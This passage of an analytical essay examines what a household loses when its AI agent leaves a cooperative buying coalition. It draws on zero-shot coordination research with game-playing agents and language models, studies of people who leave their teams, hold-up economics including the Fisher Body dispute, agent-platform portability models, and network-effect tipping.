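*D* can also be large because the usual partners are better for any agent to work with. The newcomer test can separate this from the effect of shared history if the newcomer is a fresh agent of the same make as the household's. In an invented example, the household's agent saves $200 a month on repairs with its usual partners and $130 with strangers, so *D* is $70. A fresh agent saves $150 with the usual partners and $130 with the strangers. The usual partners are therefore $20 a month better for any agent, and this lasting difference belongs in *g*, the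 monthly advantage of switching. The other $50 comes from shared history. If the household's agent makes up a quarter of the remaining shortfall each month in its new group, the losses add up to $200, which belongs in the switching cost *S*.

Researchers who train agents for cooperative games have measured this kind of gap for years. An agent's self-play score is how well it does with its training partner, usually a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is how well it does with independently trained agents. The classic results are in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without having practiced together.

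A game with ten levers shows why the gap arises. Two players choose a lever separately and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They could score 0.9 every time by both choosing the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but agents that train together have no reason to choose it.

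The same thing happened in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents separately with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another, so *D* was more than 21 points. Incompetence can't explain the low scores, because all the agents played very well with their own partners. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

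Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agents train for. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint score, *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-play maximises the average of

*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *φ* randomly relabels parts of the game that make no difference to its rules, such as the colours of the cards. A secret meaning for blue is no use if the partner sees blue as red, so the agents learn hints that survive the relabelling. Cross-play rose to 15.32. In combination with an extra training task, in which agents predicted which of their cards were playable, it reached 22.07. Scores with training partners stayed at about 24. In Hanabi, then, agents could become far more useful to strangers while giving up almost nothing with their own partners.

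Cross-play probably understates how different unfamiliar partners are in practice. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) points out that it is only a convenient stand-in for meeting completely different agents or people, because the agents all come from the same training method. Members of two coalitions could differ in their models, their software and the tasks they have practised.

### Language models meeting strangers

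Language models share a language and much knowledge before they first interact, which ought to help them work with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between. We would expect this if the players' ability mattered and familiarity did not, but the result is preliminary and covers only one pair of models.

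Other tests found that models do have incompatible habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell the other which it is. Both players gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also reveal the animal, which deducts 5 points but ensures a correct guess, for a total of 5. If two strangers are equally likely to read the light in the same way or in opposite ways, signalling earns 0 on average, so the first player should reveal the animal.

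In one game, a player who saw either a cat or a dog could reveal the animal to its partner or signal with a light. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. Gemini used its convention consistently, so it did well with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It went from revealing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light.

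Hayler and colleagues also tried a version of the lever game in which one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment. So agents can fit each other without any shared history because they run on the same model. A coalition in which most members use one provider's agents could show a large *D* from its first day, and a household that switched groups but kept its model would keep some of that fit in any group that used the same model.

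The newest models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that play cooperative games well with partners they have never met. Each model had up to two hours per attempt to test and revise its program, but could test it only against its own players. The researchers then paired programs from separate attempts. The table gives average scores over six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare orders together. The top row shows agents trained from scratch by ordinary self-play.

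| Agent | Score with own partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 170.7 | −17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181.2 | 159.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 177.8 | 156.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179.3 | 170.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 184.8 | 175.5 |

For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, *D* is about 5% of the score with their own partners. Programs written by different models also worked together, and these two models made the best pair. Some programs detected when a partner departed from a convention and established a new one during the game. Prior knowledge of the game may have helped, but probably not much, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. Hayler and colleagues' coding agents wrote each program in one go, without testing it, so better models alone do not explain the improvement over their results.

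Averages also hide some bad cases. In one kitchen, Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with its own partner and 120 with strangers.

In another experiment, Chirra and colleagues changed the instructions so that the models wrote programs to score as high as possible with their own partner, ignoring strangers. More capable models scored higher with that partner, but the gap between their scores with partners and with strangers also widened. These instructions are closer than the original ones to the incentives in a coalition, which normally rewards its members for what they achieve together. More capable agents can work with strangers, but a coalition that never requires this may end up with agents that work well only with each other.

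### The group's loss and the leaver's loss

Vu and colleagues tested how a team performs without its specialists, using difficult science questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Without them, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.4% and the cost of answering rose from $0.88 to $2.26. The model that assembles the team had replaced the missing specialists with larger, more complicated groups of generalists.

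When the specialists kept their roles but lost their memories, accuracy fell only to 61.4%, at a cost of $0.94, so most of the benefit came from the role descriptions rather than accumulated experience. The roles were also cheap to recreate. Training the whole system cost $1.38 and took 53 minutes, and five separate runs produced much the same chemistry, biology and physics specialists.

None of this measures what a departing specialist would lose. A team could do much worse without its physicist, even if the physicist immediately did as well in another team. The household's agent could also perform poorly for months after leaving a group of 3,000 whose results barely changed. To measure the specialist's loss, researchers would have to follow it to a new team and compare its results in the two teams.

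Xie and colleagues came a little closer by training a team of three small models for 20 rounds and then replacing the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a newer 8-billion-parameter one. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately dropped by 18% and recovered only gradually, even though the new model was more capable. The drop largely disappeared when the new model first trained on 500 samples of the team's conversations.

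The household's agent would be the newcomer in its second group. This result suggests that it would start poorly even if it were good at the job, but that the second group could shorten this period by sharing examples of its members' conversations. The group may hesitate to share them because they could contain information about other households. However, the models in the experiment had adapted to each other through their weights. If the second group's agents coordinate through written notes instead, the newcomer should need less preparation.

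### What people lose when they leave their teams

Studies of people do track how the person who leaves performs afterwards. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) examined 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They measured performance by the annual ranking in the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which is based on the votes of professional investors. Analysts who changed employer did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria put the average fall at about 20%.

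The decline was most pronounced among analysts who moved without their colleagues and among those who joined banks with weaker research departments. Analysts who moved to better banks had no significant decline. The part of the loss that comes from a worse employer belongs in *g*. Moves between equally capable banks come closer to isolating the loss from what the analyst had to rebuild, and after those moves the decline lasted two years.

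The comparison between lone movers and teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because banks choose whom to hire as a group and may pick teams that were already doing especially well. Investors' votes may also reflect how visible an analyst's employer is. Still, the pattern suggests that a household could keep much of its agent's partner-specific skill by leaving together with the few members whose agents work most closely with its own.

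Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided the problem that people choose when to move by studying what happened to American inventors when a co-inventor died prematurely. Using tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012, they compared these survivors with co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors' earnings were about 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by about 15%. The effect was concentrated in close-knit teams. The researchers concluded that collaborations become more valuable with experience, and that disruption at the inventors' firms was not the main explanation.

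The 15% is the loss from one missing partner, whereas a household that leaves its group loses all of its partners at once. But a household might be able to replace a partner more closely than an inventor can replace a dead colleague, by hiring another agent built on the same model and, if the old partner's owner agrees, giving it the same notes. Agents that exchange thousands of messages a day could also build trust and learn each other's ways much sooner than people, who take years. The human figures therefore show that partner-specific capital exists and that losing it can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how long agents would need to replace it.

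### Could an agent simply read the instructions?

A general-purpose model can take on a new role as soon as someone describes the role to it. If the household's agent only has to take on a new role, co-specialization is shallow and does little to make leaving harder.

The Hanabi results of Chirra and colleagues are good evidence for this view. The researchers paired the models' programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players and scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the bot, and 20.25 when the model was given a written description of the conventions before writing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.42 to 18.54. The description thus removed most of the disadvantage of being an unfamiliar partner, without any practice with the bot.

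But players had already written this guide, with worked examples. A coalition's agents may never describe their shorthand to anyone, and some of it may exist only in their weights. Even good instructions can have side effects. When Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short text telling them not to rely on arbitrary conventions, the agents chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game every time, but in other games the text kept them from developing a useful convention as they played. Instructions also don't make up for the second group not knowing what the newcomer is good at.

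The evidence currently favors the shallow view for agents that keep their weights fixed and write down how they work. That view is much less convincing for agents that train together, or for groups that assign work by past results. A coalition partly chooses which of these it resembles, and one that wants to keep its members has little reason to write a guide for those who leave.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which several groups of agents, each serving a different principal, work together for months on realistic tasks. At intervals, the researchers would move some agents to an equally capable group. Some of these agents would arrive with nothing, some with their own memory, and some with both their memory and the new group's written guide. Fresh agents would join at the same time for comparison. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports a related test, in which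 a new model takes over another's work partway through, and uses a precaution that would be useful here. Part of its analysis includes only cases in which both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks, so that a better or worse starting point does not distort the comparison.

If agents with the guide soon do as well with new partners as they did with their old ones, however long they had worked with the old ones, co-specialization is shallow. If the performance gap is larger for agents with a longer shared history, and neither memory nor the guide closes it, the household would lose something by switching that it can only rebuild by working with its new partners.

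## Hold-up: what a coalition can demand once leaving is costly

A switching cost harms the household only if its group worsens the terms it offered at the start, but the group can worsen them somewhat without losing the household. In the earlier illustration, the switching cost *S* is $12,000, and the household moves only for a permanent gain of more than $120 a month. The second group already offers $100 a month more, so the first could raise its fees by almost $20 a month and still keep the household. If the second group had kept to its original offer of about $33 more a month, the first could raise them by almost $87.

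Economists use the term hold-up for demanding better terms from a partner that has already made investments it cannot use elsewhere. According to *The holdup game* (2020), the modern use of the term probably goes back to Victor Goldberg in 1976. He described a firm that can choose among several suppliers before it decides where to build a plant, but afterwards depends on one that faces much less competition.

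### From many bidders to one partner

Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) traces it to specific assets, which lose value when put to another use. Many bidders may compete for a contract at first, but once the parties have invested in such assets, only a few can realistically trade with each other, both during the contract and at renewal. A factory next to its main customer is specific from the day it opens. Other assets become specific as people learn on the job, which is mostly how the household's agent came to fit its group.

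Suppose six groups wanted the household as a member two years ago. All six may still be recruiting, which makes the market competitive for newcomers. But counting the groups would not reveal the power that the household's own group has over it, now that the household can no longer easily move to the other five.

Williamson expects most partners to keep their promises most of the time. They are more likely to exploit each other when something happens that the contract did not cover and a lot of money is at stake. The household would therefore be at greater risk during a winter of storms that tripled its members' claims than at an ordinary renewal.

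### How much a partner can take

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the standard way to measure this exposure in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, the owner of a printing press rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Operating costs are $1,500 a day and the press itself costs $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even. Once the press is installed, moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is the rental income minus operating costs and that $1,000, or $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

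A second publisher would pay $3,500 for the same service, so the first can cut its payment from $5,500 to just above $3,500 and the owner will still stay. This $2,000 difference is the appropriable quasi-rent, the part of a return that a partner can take without making the investor leave. With no second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk. The second group's better offer protects the household in the same way, reducing what the first group can take from $120 a month to $20.

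The press owner can also hold up the publisher, for instance by claiming that the press has broken down and asking for more money when tomorrow's paper has to go out. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who were in less of a hurry and could use a press anywhere in the country, generally did not. Urgency matters for the household too. The group could extract a concession just by threatening to delay the half-negotiated water damage claim by a few weeks, but it would have less leverage over an electricity contract that ends in six months.

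People also spend money to avoid this position. A publisher may pay for standby presses it would not otherwise need, and an owner may choose a less specialized machine. A household that feared hold-up might keep a second set of records, or tell its agent not to rely on the group's price data.

### When only one side depends on the other

How much the coalition actually takes depends on bargaining. Suppose, with invented figures, that a member and its coalition produce a joint value of 200. If talks fail, the member gets its outside option *a* and the coalition gets *b*. If they agree, each receives as much as its outside option and half of whatever is left, so the member's share is

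*a* + (200 − *a* − *b*)/2 = (200 + *a* − *b*)/2.

| Situation | Member's outside option | Coalition's outside option | Member's share | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either depends on the other | 60 | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| Only the member has become dependent | 20 | 80 | 70 | 130 |
| Both have become dependent | 20 | 40 | 90 | 110 |

Only the difference between the outside options affects the split. The member loses 20 when its own option gets worse, and recovers the 20 when the coalition's option falls by the same amount. Mutual dependence can therefore protect a member from the loss that one-sided dependence causes, but it also makes failed talks more harmful. If talks fail in the last case, the two sides together lose 140, compared with 60 in the first.

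A household in a group of 3,000 is normally in the weaker position, because the group would lose little if it left. The agent that negotiates with plumbers for 40 neighbours is better protected, at least until another agent learns the job.

Adapting may even bring the member no gain. Suppose the partnership was worth 160 before the agent adapted, with outside options of 60 for the member and 80 for the coalition. The member's share was then 70 and the coalition's was 90. Adaptation raises the joint value to 200 but lowers the member's outside option to 20, so the member still gets 70 while the coalition gets 130. A member that foresaw this would spend nothing on adapting, even though adapting raises the joint value by 40.

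The equal split is an assumption. In other bargaining models, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Every outside option in the table is worth less than 100, so under these models each side would get 100 in all three cases. The member would then lose nothing by being dependent, provided the coalition could not dictate the terms.

### Cheap to join, expensive to stay

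Groups that expect to earn extra from established members have a reason to compete for new ones. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call the result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In their simplest model, two identical firms have costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂ per customer in two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second. A customer who changes firms bears a switching cost *s*. In the second period the rival offers *c*₂, so the current supplier can charge just under *c*₂ + *s*. Both firms see this extra *s* coming and compete for it, which drives the first price down to *c*₁ − *s*. The customer pays

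(*c*₁ − *s*) + (*c*₂ + *s*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂,

exactly as much as if switching were free. If a group costs $100 per household a year to run and *s* is $60, the household pays $40 in the first year and $160 in the second. It doesn't need to foresee the increase, because competition gives it the discount anyway.

Low introductory prices also offset higher later prices when the model has many periods, provided that new firms can enter freely. Newcomers then pay *c* − *φδs* and established customers pay *c* + (1 − *φδ*)*s*, where *φ* is the chance that a customer is still in the market next period and *δ* is the value today of a dollar next period. If *φδ* is 0.9, a group charges newcomers $46 and established members $106. Established members pay $60 more than newcomers but only $6 more than their membership costs the group. A large gap between the two fees is therefore weak evidence that a group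 is exploiting its members.

Farrell and Klemperer think that markets usually work less well than this. A discount equal to a large switching cost can require a negative price. To give back the whole $12,000 in advance, the group would have had to pay the household thousands of dollars to join, and other people would have joined for the money and left. Firms may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts. Firms that must charge everyone the same price usually compromise between exploiting old customers and attracting new ones. Firms with many locked-in customers tend to compete less for their rivals' customers. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices, and the limited evidence from markets and laboratory experiments supports this.

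Low prices followed by high ones do harm even if the early discounts equal the later markups. People buy too much while the price is low and too little afterwards, and they misjudge when switching is worthwhile because they rely on those prices.

Coalitions complicate the simple model in two ways. First, the model assumes that everybody knows *s* from the start, but no group could have predicted how closely the household's agent would come to fit its partners, so none would have offered a discount for it. Second, if the members own the group, established members pay for the newcomers' discount. This evens out for a household that once received the same discount, but a founding member that paid full cost in the first year gets only the higher charges.

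A coalition can exploit a locked-in member in ways other than raising its fees. Farrell and Klemperer note that a firm can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality as well as high prices, and that a promise about price helps little if quality is hard to specify. A coalition could put a long-standing member's claims at the back of the queue. The household would see how long its own claim took but not how long others waited. The coalition could also limit access to the shared memory, so that the household has to pay to look up repair prices its own agent recorded. Or it could reduce the household's voting weight, which has no immediate financial effect but makes the next increase easier to pass.

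### A model of agent platforms

The threat of later charges can discourage investment from the start. Chupeng Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models this for developers who offer their AI agents through a platform. A developer builds connections to suppliers, tests the agent and accumulates a record of completed tasks, much of which is worth less on any other platform. The moves come in this order:

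1. The platform commits to a degree of portability, *p*, from 0 (the developer can take no record away) to 1 (it can take as much as is feasible), and to how reliable the evidence in the record will be.
2. A second platform announces how much of such a record it will recognize.
3. Each developer chooses its investment, *e*, at a cost of *ce*²/2.
4. The first platform sees the investments and sets its fees, or equivalent terms such as how many tasks it sends to each agent.
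5. Each developer stays, moves or, where the rules allow, works on both platforms.

The hold-up occurs at the fourth step. The platform cannot credibly fix all its terms in advance, because computing costs change and it may have to stop sending work to an unsafe agent. In the basic version, it leaves each developer only as much as the developer could earn by leaving, *r*(*p*)*e*. The developer therefore chooses *e* to maximize

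*r*(*p*)*e* − *ce*²/2,

which gives *e* = *r*(*p*)/*c*. The value of the investment to the platform does not appear in this result. Developers invest only for the return they could take elsewhere, and a portable record increases that return. It can increase investment even if no developer ever leaves, because the possibility of leaving limits what the platform can charge.

In Xie's numerical illustration, *r*(*p*) is 0.8 + 2*p* and *c* is 4. Investment is then 0.2 without portability and 0.7 with full portability. The best level for the platform and developers together, ignoring the costs of portability, is about 0.65.

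The platform can earn more by allowing some portability. With fairly reliable evidence, its profit in the illustration is highest when portability, *p*, is 0.42. Investment is then about 0.41, twice the level without portability, and profit is about a quarter higher. Full portability would leave the platform with less profit than no portability.

More generally, a platform profits from offering a little portability if the extra investment by developers is worth more to it than the total cost of portability. The platform has to leave developers a higher return on everything they build, not just on the additional part. It also bears the cost of exporting records, loses some business to rivals and has to deal with false or outdated records. If developers would invest barely any more, the platform does best to offer no portability. The platform gains most from portability when one agent makes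 others more useful, as a payment agent does for agents that book travel or order supplies.

These results hold even if the platform cannot take everything. In an extension where developers have some bargaining power, they still invest too little as long as the platform has some too, and portability still helps.

A promise to limit fees would also protect developers. Xie finds that either this promise or portability can be less burdensome. A fee promise is a burden when the platform needs to adapt its terms. Portability leaves the platform free to adapt them but creates risks for privacy and accuracy, and it fails if the second platform does not recognize the record.

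The model has not yet been tested on data from real developers. Xie had five small open-weight AI models make simulated decisions in 600 calls. In the developer's role, they invested no more when a fee promise or portability protected their return, although the correct response was to invest 1.33 units more on average. Only 22.9% of all their choices were optimal, so the result probably reflects poor arithmetic and is little evidence about how developers behave.

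### From developers to households

The order of moves carries over well, since the household's agent adapts first and the group can reset its terms at the next renewal. If the household could take its records to a second group that accepted them, the first group could not raise its charges as much, even if the household stayed.

Expected fees probably affect the household's investment less than a developer's. Developers decide how much to build, whereas much of the household's investment is a by-product of ordinary use. Its agent learns the claims procedure by filing claims, and would probably do so even if the household expected higher fees later. Under Xie's condition, the group has little reason to offer portability when investment responds this weakly. Households may therefore need the protection as much as developers do, but the group may be less likely to offer it to them voluntarily.

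The household chooses to make some of its contributions, such as guaranteeing another member's bill, promising to use less power at peak hours and perhaps sharing its consumption data. It could refuse to make any of these if it expected hold-up. A group that depends on such contributions therefore has the same motive as Xie's platform to make leaving easier. The group would still have to keep other people's information out of the exported records, since even full portability in the model does not let private data move without permission.

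### Reputation and long contracts

As a student in 1932, Ronald Coase asked American businessmen about the risk of investing in equipment that suits only one customer. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he recalls that they were not much worried because they thought contracts could deal with it. For instance, the customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant.

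Reputation helps where contracts have gaps, because a partner that behaves badly loses future business. If the household's group took the extra $20 a month from each of its 3,000 members, it would gain $720,000 a year. It would hold back only if it expected to lose more than that from members leaving and fewer people joining. Personal agents could make reputation a stronger restraint by comparing how groups treat their established members before recommending one. Reputation is a weaker restraint on a group that has stopped recruiting, or one that delays claims in ways outsiders can't see.

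Williamson lists further supports, such as audits, special procedures for settling disputes, and "hostages", which are things of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, a group could deposit $500 per household with a third party and lose the money if it raised fees faster than an agreed index.

A long contract can rule out particular charges, but no one can foresee everything it ought to cover. The best-known example of such a contract going wrong is also the most disputed.

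### The dispute over Fisher Body

In 1919, General Motors (GM) bought 60% of Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. It also agreed to buy its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher had to invest in plants and tools that suited GM's cars, and the exclusive contract prevented GM from threatening to buy elsewhere. GM bought the remaining 40% in 1926.

Benjamin Klein and colleagues explained GM's purchase of Fisher as a way out of a hold-up. In Klein's later account, which built on their article, demand for closed cars soared and Fisher exploited its contract with GM. It used too much labour and refused to put its plants next to GM's, because each extra dollar of wages or transport earned it another 17.6 cents. The case became the standard example of hold-up in economics.

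Coase replied that no hold-up took place. The body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 stood near GM's own, and GM paid for at least one of them. Several of the Fisher brothers held senior positions at GM, and GM was unlikely to have promoted people who were cheating it. Coase also pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames with equipment largely specific to GM and worked harmoniously with it for decades without a merger.

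Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924 and placed the hold-up in 1925 and 1926, when GM's purchases of closed bodies roughly tripled. Fisher refused to build a plant in Flint, beside GM's Buick factory. It kept sending bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away, and charged GM the extra costs plus a 17.6% markup. In Klein's view, contract terms and reputation together prevent hold-up only within a "self-enforcing range", and the jump in demand pushed GM and Fisher outside it. GM could not then buy elsewhere because of the exclusivity that had protected Fisher.

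Benjamin Klein's account changed again in a 2007 article that placed a hold-up in 1922, as the economist Peter Klein reported in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007). In *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), Benjamin Klein grants that all the new plants of 1922–24 stood next to GM's, but he distinguishes Fisher's threat not to build them there from the way it carried out the hold-up. The distinction is reasonable, since nobody needs to carry out a threat that works, but it means that the plants' location can no longer settle the question. Because the date given for the hold-up has moved from 1924 to 1925 and then to 1922, the case is poor evidence that hold-up is common.

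The wider theory does not depend on it. Williamson cites more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, which broadly support the theory's predictions, such as that firms tend to produce in-house whatever requires highly specific investments. These tests show that firms organize themselves as if such dependence were costly, but not how often hold-up occurs, because a firm that merges with its trading partner in time avoids it.

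If Klein's account of 1925 is right, a five-year limit on fees could work well for the household in ordinary years but fail after the winter of storms, when the group might cut service instead of raising fees. If the household had promised to buy only through the group in return for the limit, it could not then get its claims handled elsewhere.

### Joint ownership

Klein and colleagues expected firms to solve hold-up problems by putting both assets under one owner, as GM did. A coalition could do the equivalent by letting its members own it. Any extra profit from higher fees would then go back to the members.

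Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, found that merging with Fisher Body made GM more vulnerable to hold-up. GM had bought into the company mainly for the Fisher brothers' expertise, which it could not own, and Freeland argues that the brothers successfully held up GM after becoming its employees. *The holdup game* quotes William du Pont, who in 1934 described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up". A few agents with skills that a whole coalition relies on could make the same threat, whoever owns the coalition.

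Ownership also gives the household only one vote in 3,000. Klein and colleagues cite the economist Frank Knight's warning that a corporation has to protect its members "against each other's predatory propensities". Recent joiners, who could still leave easily, might form a majority and vote to raise the fees of the longest-standing members. Charging everyone the same fee would prevent this, but the group could then no longer offer discounts to attract new households.

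## Network effects: leaving alone and leaving together

So far, the second group has offered the household $100 a month more whether it joins alone or with its neighbours. That is unlikely for a buying group, because an insurer gives bigger discounts to groups that bring it more customers. If many members left together, the second group could offer each of them more than it could offer the household alone. The household's gain from switching, *g*, therefore depends on what the other 2,999 members do.

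### Direct and indirect effects

Farrell and Klemperer call a network effect direct when users benefit from one another's presence, as speakers of a language do, and indirect when users benefit because their numbers attract another group. For example, the more photographers use a film format, the more shops will develop it.

The household's group could have both direct and indirect network effects. Each new member benefits the others directly by giving them another household to trade peak-hour electricity promises with, adding its repair bills to the shared price records and increasing the group's bargaining power with insurers. A larger group also benefits members indirectly, because it gives repair firms a reason to build booking software for its agents and an insurer a reason to design a policy around its claims records. A new rival would struggle to match these services, because firms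 wait for a group to have enough members before serving it, while households wait for those services before joining.

Members can also get in each other's way, as when 3,000 households want the same plumbers after a storm. A network effect exists only if the gains from having more members outweigh this crowding. In some markets the gains are large. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that existing users were worth up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet program in the late 1980s.

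When people choose one after another, the early choices constrain the later ones. Farrell and Klemperer call the result "collective switching costs". The household bears its own switching cost, *S*, whatever the others do, but a collective switching cost disappears if enough members move together. Even a household with perfectly portable records and no commitments could therefore be locked in by other members' choices.

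### A hundred members and a better rival

Suppose a coalition has 100 members and each gains 1 for every fellow member, or 99 in all. A rival coalition has no members yet and works the same way, except that it gives each member an extra 20. Nobody has an individual switching cost. If *m* members have already left for the rival, the next member gets 99 − *m* by staying and *m* + 20 by following.

| Members who have left | Next member's gain from staying | Next member's gain from following |
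|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 20 |
| 20 | 79 | 40 |
| 39 | 60 | 59 |
| 40 | 59 | 60 |
| 80 | 19 | 100 |
| 99 | 0 | 119 |

If all 100 members moved, each would get 119 instead of 99. But a member who leaves alone gets only 20, so nobody wants to start. Once 40 have left, the next member gains by following, and each departure makes following more attractive to the rest. The movement then tips, meaning it continues without further encouragement. If fewer than 40 have left, they would do better to go back.

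Leavers can still be worse off after tipping than they were at the start. When 41 have left, they get 60 each and the remaining 59 members get 58 each, so everyone has lost about 40. A member does better by following than by staying once 40 others have left, but a group needs 81 people to be sure of gaining even if nobody follows, since each of them then gets 80 + 20 = 100. The members' combined gain falls from 9,900 to 5,850 when 45 have left and returns to 9,900 only when 90 have.

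If one member left each day, the first to leave would collect 1,560 less over the first 40 days than a member who waited, so every member would prefer to be the forty-first to leave.

Individual switching costs make a joint move even harder. If replacing memory, skills and commitments costs each member the equivalent of 10 per period, the next member follows only after 45 have left, and a group that leaves together needs 91 members to be better off than at the start. At a cost of 20, the move is not worthwhile even if every member leaves.

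The example assumes that the hundredth member adds as much as the second, which is probably too strong for a buying group. Suppose instead that a member gains nothing from fellow members beyond the first 50. Everyone then starts with the benefit of 50 fellow members, and a group of only 32 can leave and be better off. If an insurer offers its best price to any group above a certain size, the household may need to persuade only the people on a few streets rather than most of the coalition.

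### Why members wait

One economic argument holds that the hundred members should be able to leave without any special arrangement, but Farrell and Klemperer find it convincing only for two groups of users, not for many. The argument assumes that each member decides once, in turn. The last member would certainly follow 99 others. The member before can foresee this and would follow too, and so on back to the first, who leaves knowing that everyone else will come. Farrell and Klemperer doubt this for many users because the first member has to trust a long chain of other people's reasoning.

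The argument also depends on each member having only one chance to leave. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2021) give users repeated chances to move from an established platform to a better one. The chances arrive at random, for instance when a user sees an advertisement. The model has no switching costs and assumes the beliefs most favourable to moving. Even so, users may all wait and never move, because someone who turns down an early chance keeps the old network while it is large and can move later.

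Extra chances to leave therefore protect the established platform. A user with only one chance to move risks being left behind for good by staying. If users can move at any time after they first hear of the rival, they move only if the rival would be better even with nobody else on it, unless they arrange to move together at a later date. In the 100-member example, the rival's bonus would have to exceed 99 instead of 20.

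A personal agent that checks rival offers every month overcomes its principal's inattention, but it can also wait more safely, because it will not miss the right moment to move. Faster migration doesn't give patient users more reason to move now, either. Biglaiser and colleagues show that, for these users, it makes moving now and waiting more attractive by the same amount.

How members hear about the rival does matter. Let *h* be the share of members still in the old coalition, *b* the value of having everyone together and *k* the rival's bonus. With patient members and equally strong network effects in both coalitions, migration can get going only if

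(*b* + *k*)/(2*b*) ≥ ∫*h*² d*t* / ∫*h* d*t*.

The right-hand side is ½ if members learn of the rival through steady announcements, and it approaches 1 if they learn of it only from members who have already moved. Word of mouth is slow at first, so the earliest movers spend a long time nearly alone. In the example, *b* is about 100 and *k* is 20, so the left-hand side is 0.6. The condition then holds if announcements reach each member at least 0.41 times as often as members meet one another. Agents that read a public comparison of coalitions should easily meet it, provided they can move only occasionally, such as at contract renewals.

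Biglaiser and colleagues use the same reasoning to interpret Microsoft's 2018 purchase of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The European Commission approved the purchase partly because developers were able and willing to switch if Microsoft made the site worse. Developers presumably hear of alternatives from news sites and bulletin boards, which reach many of them at once.

A rival can also encourage early movers by limiting its size slightly. If it accepts only 95 members, the five left behind will have just 4 each, so waiting becomes risky. Belonging to both coalitions for a while would also make moving easier.

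These results are all theoretical, and Biglaiser and colleagues know of no statistical estimates of the size of an established platform's advantage. They also leave out communication that would let users agree on when to move, which is probably what agents could do most easily.

### What people would pay to leave together

The clearest measurements of the difference between leaving alone and leaving together come from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, described in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the student would need if all other participants at the university were asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need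 to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves. Students knew that their answers could decide whether they received a real offer.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

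The answers are consistent with one another. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$24, and being the only one to quit is worth −$79. The average user is therefore $55 better off using TikTok than quitting alone, but would be better off still if nobody on campus used it. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without map apps, which are less social.

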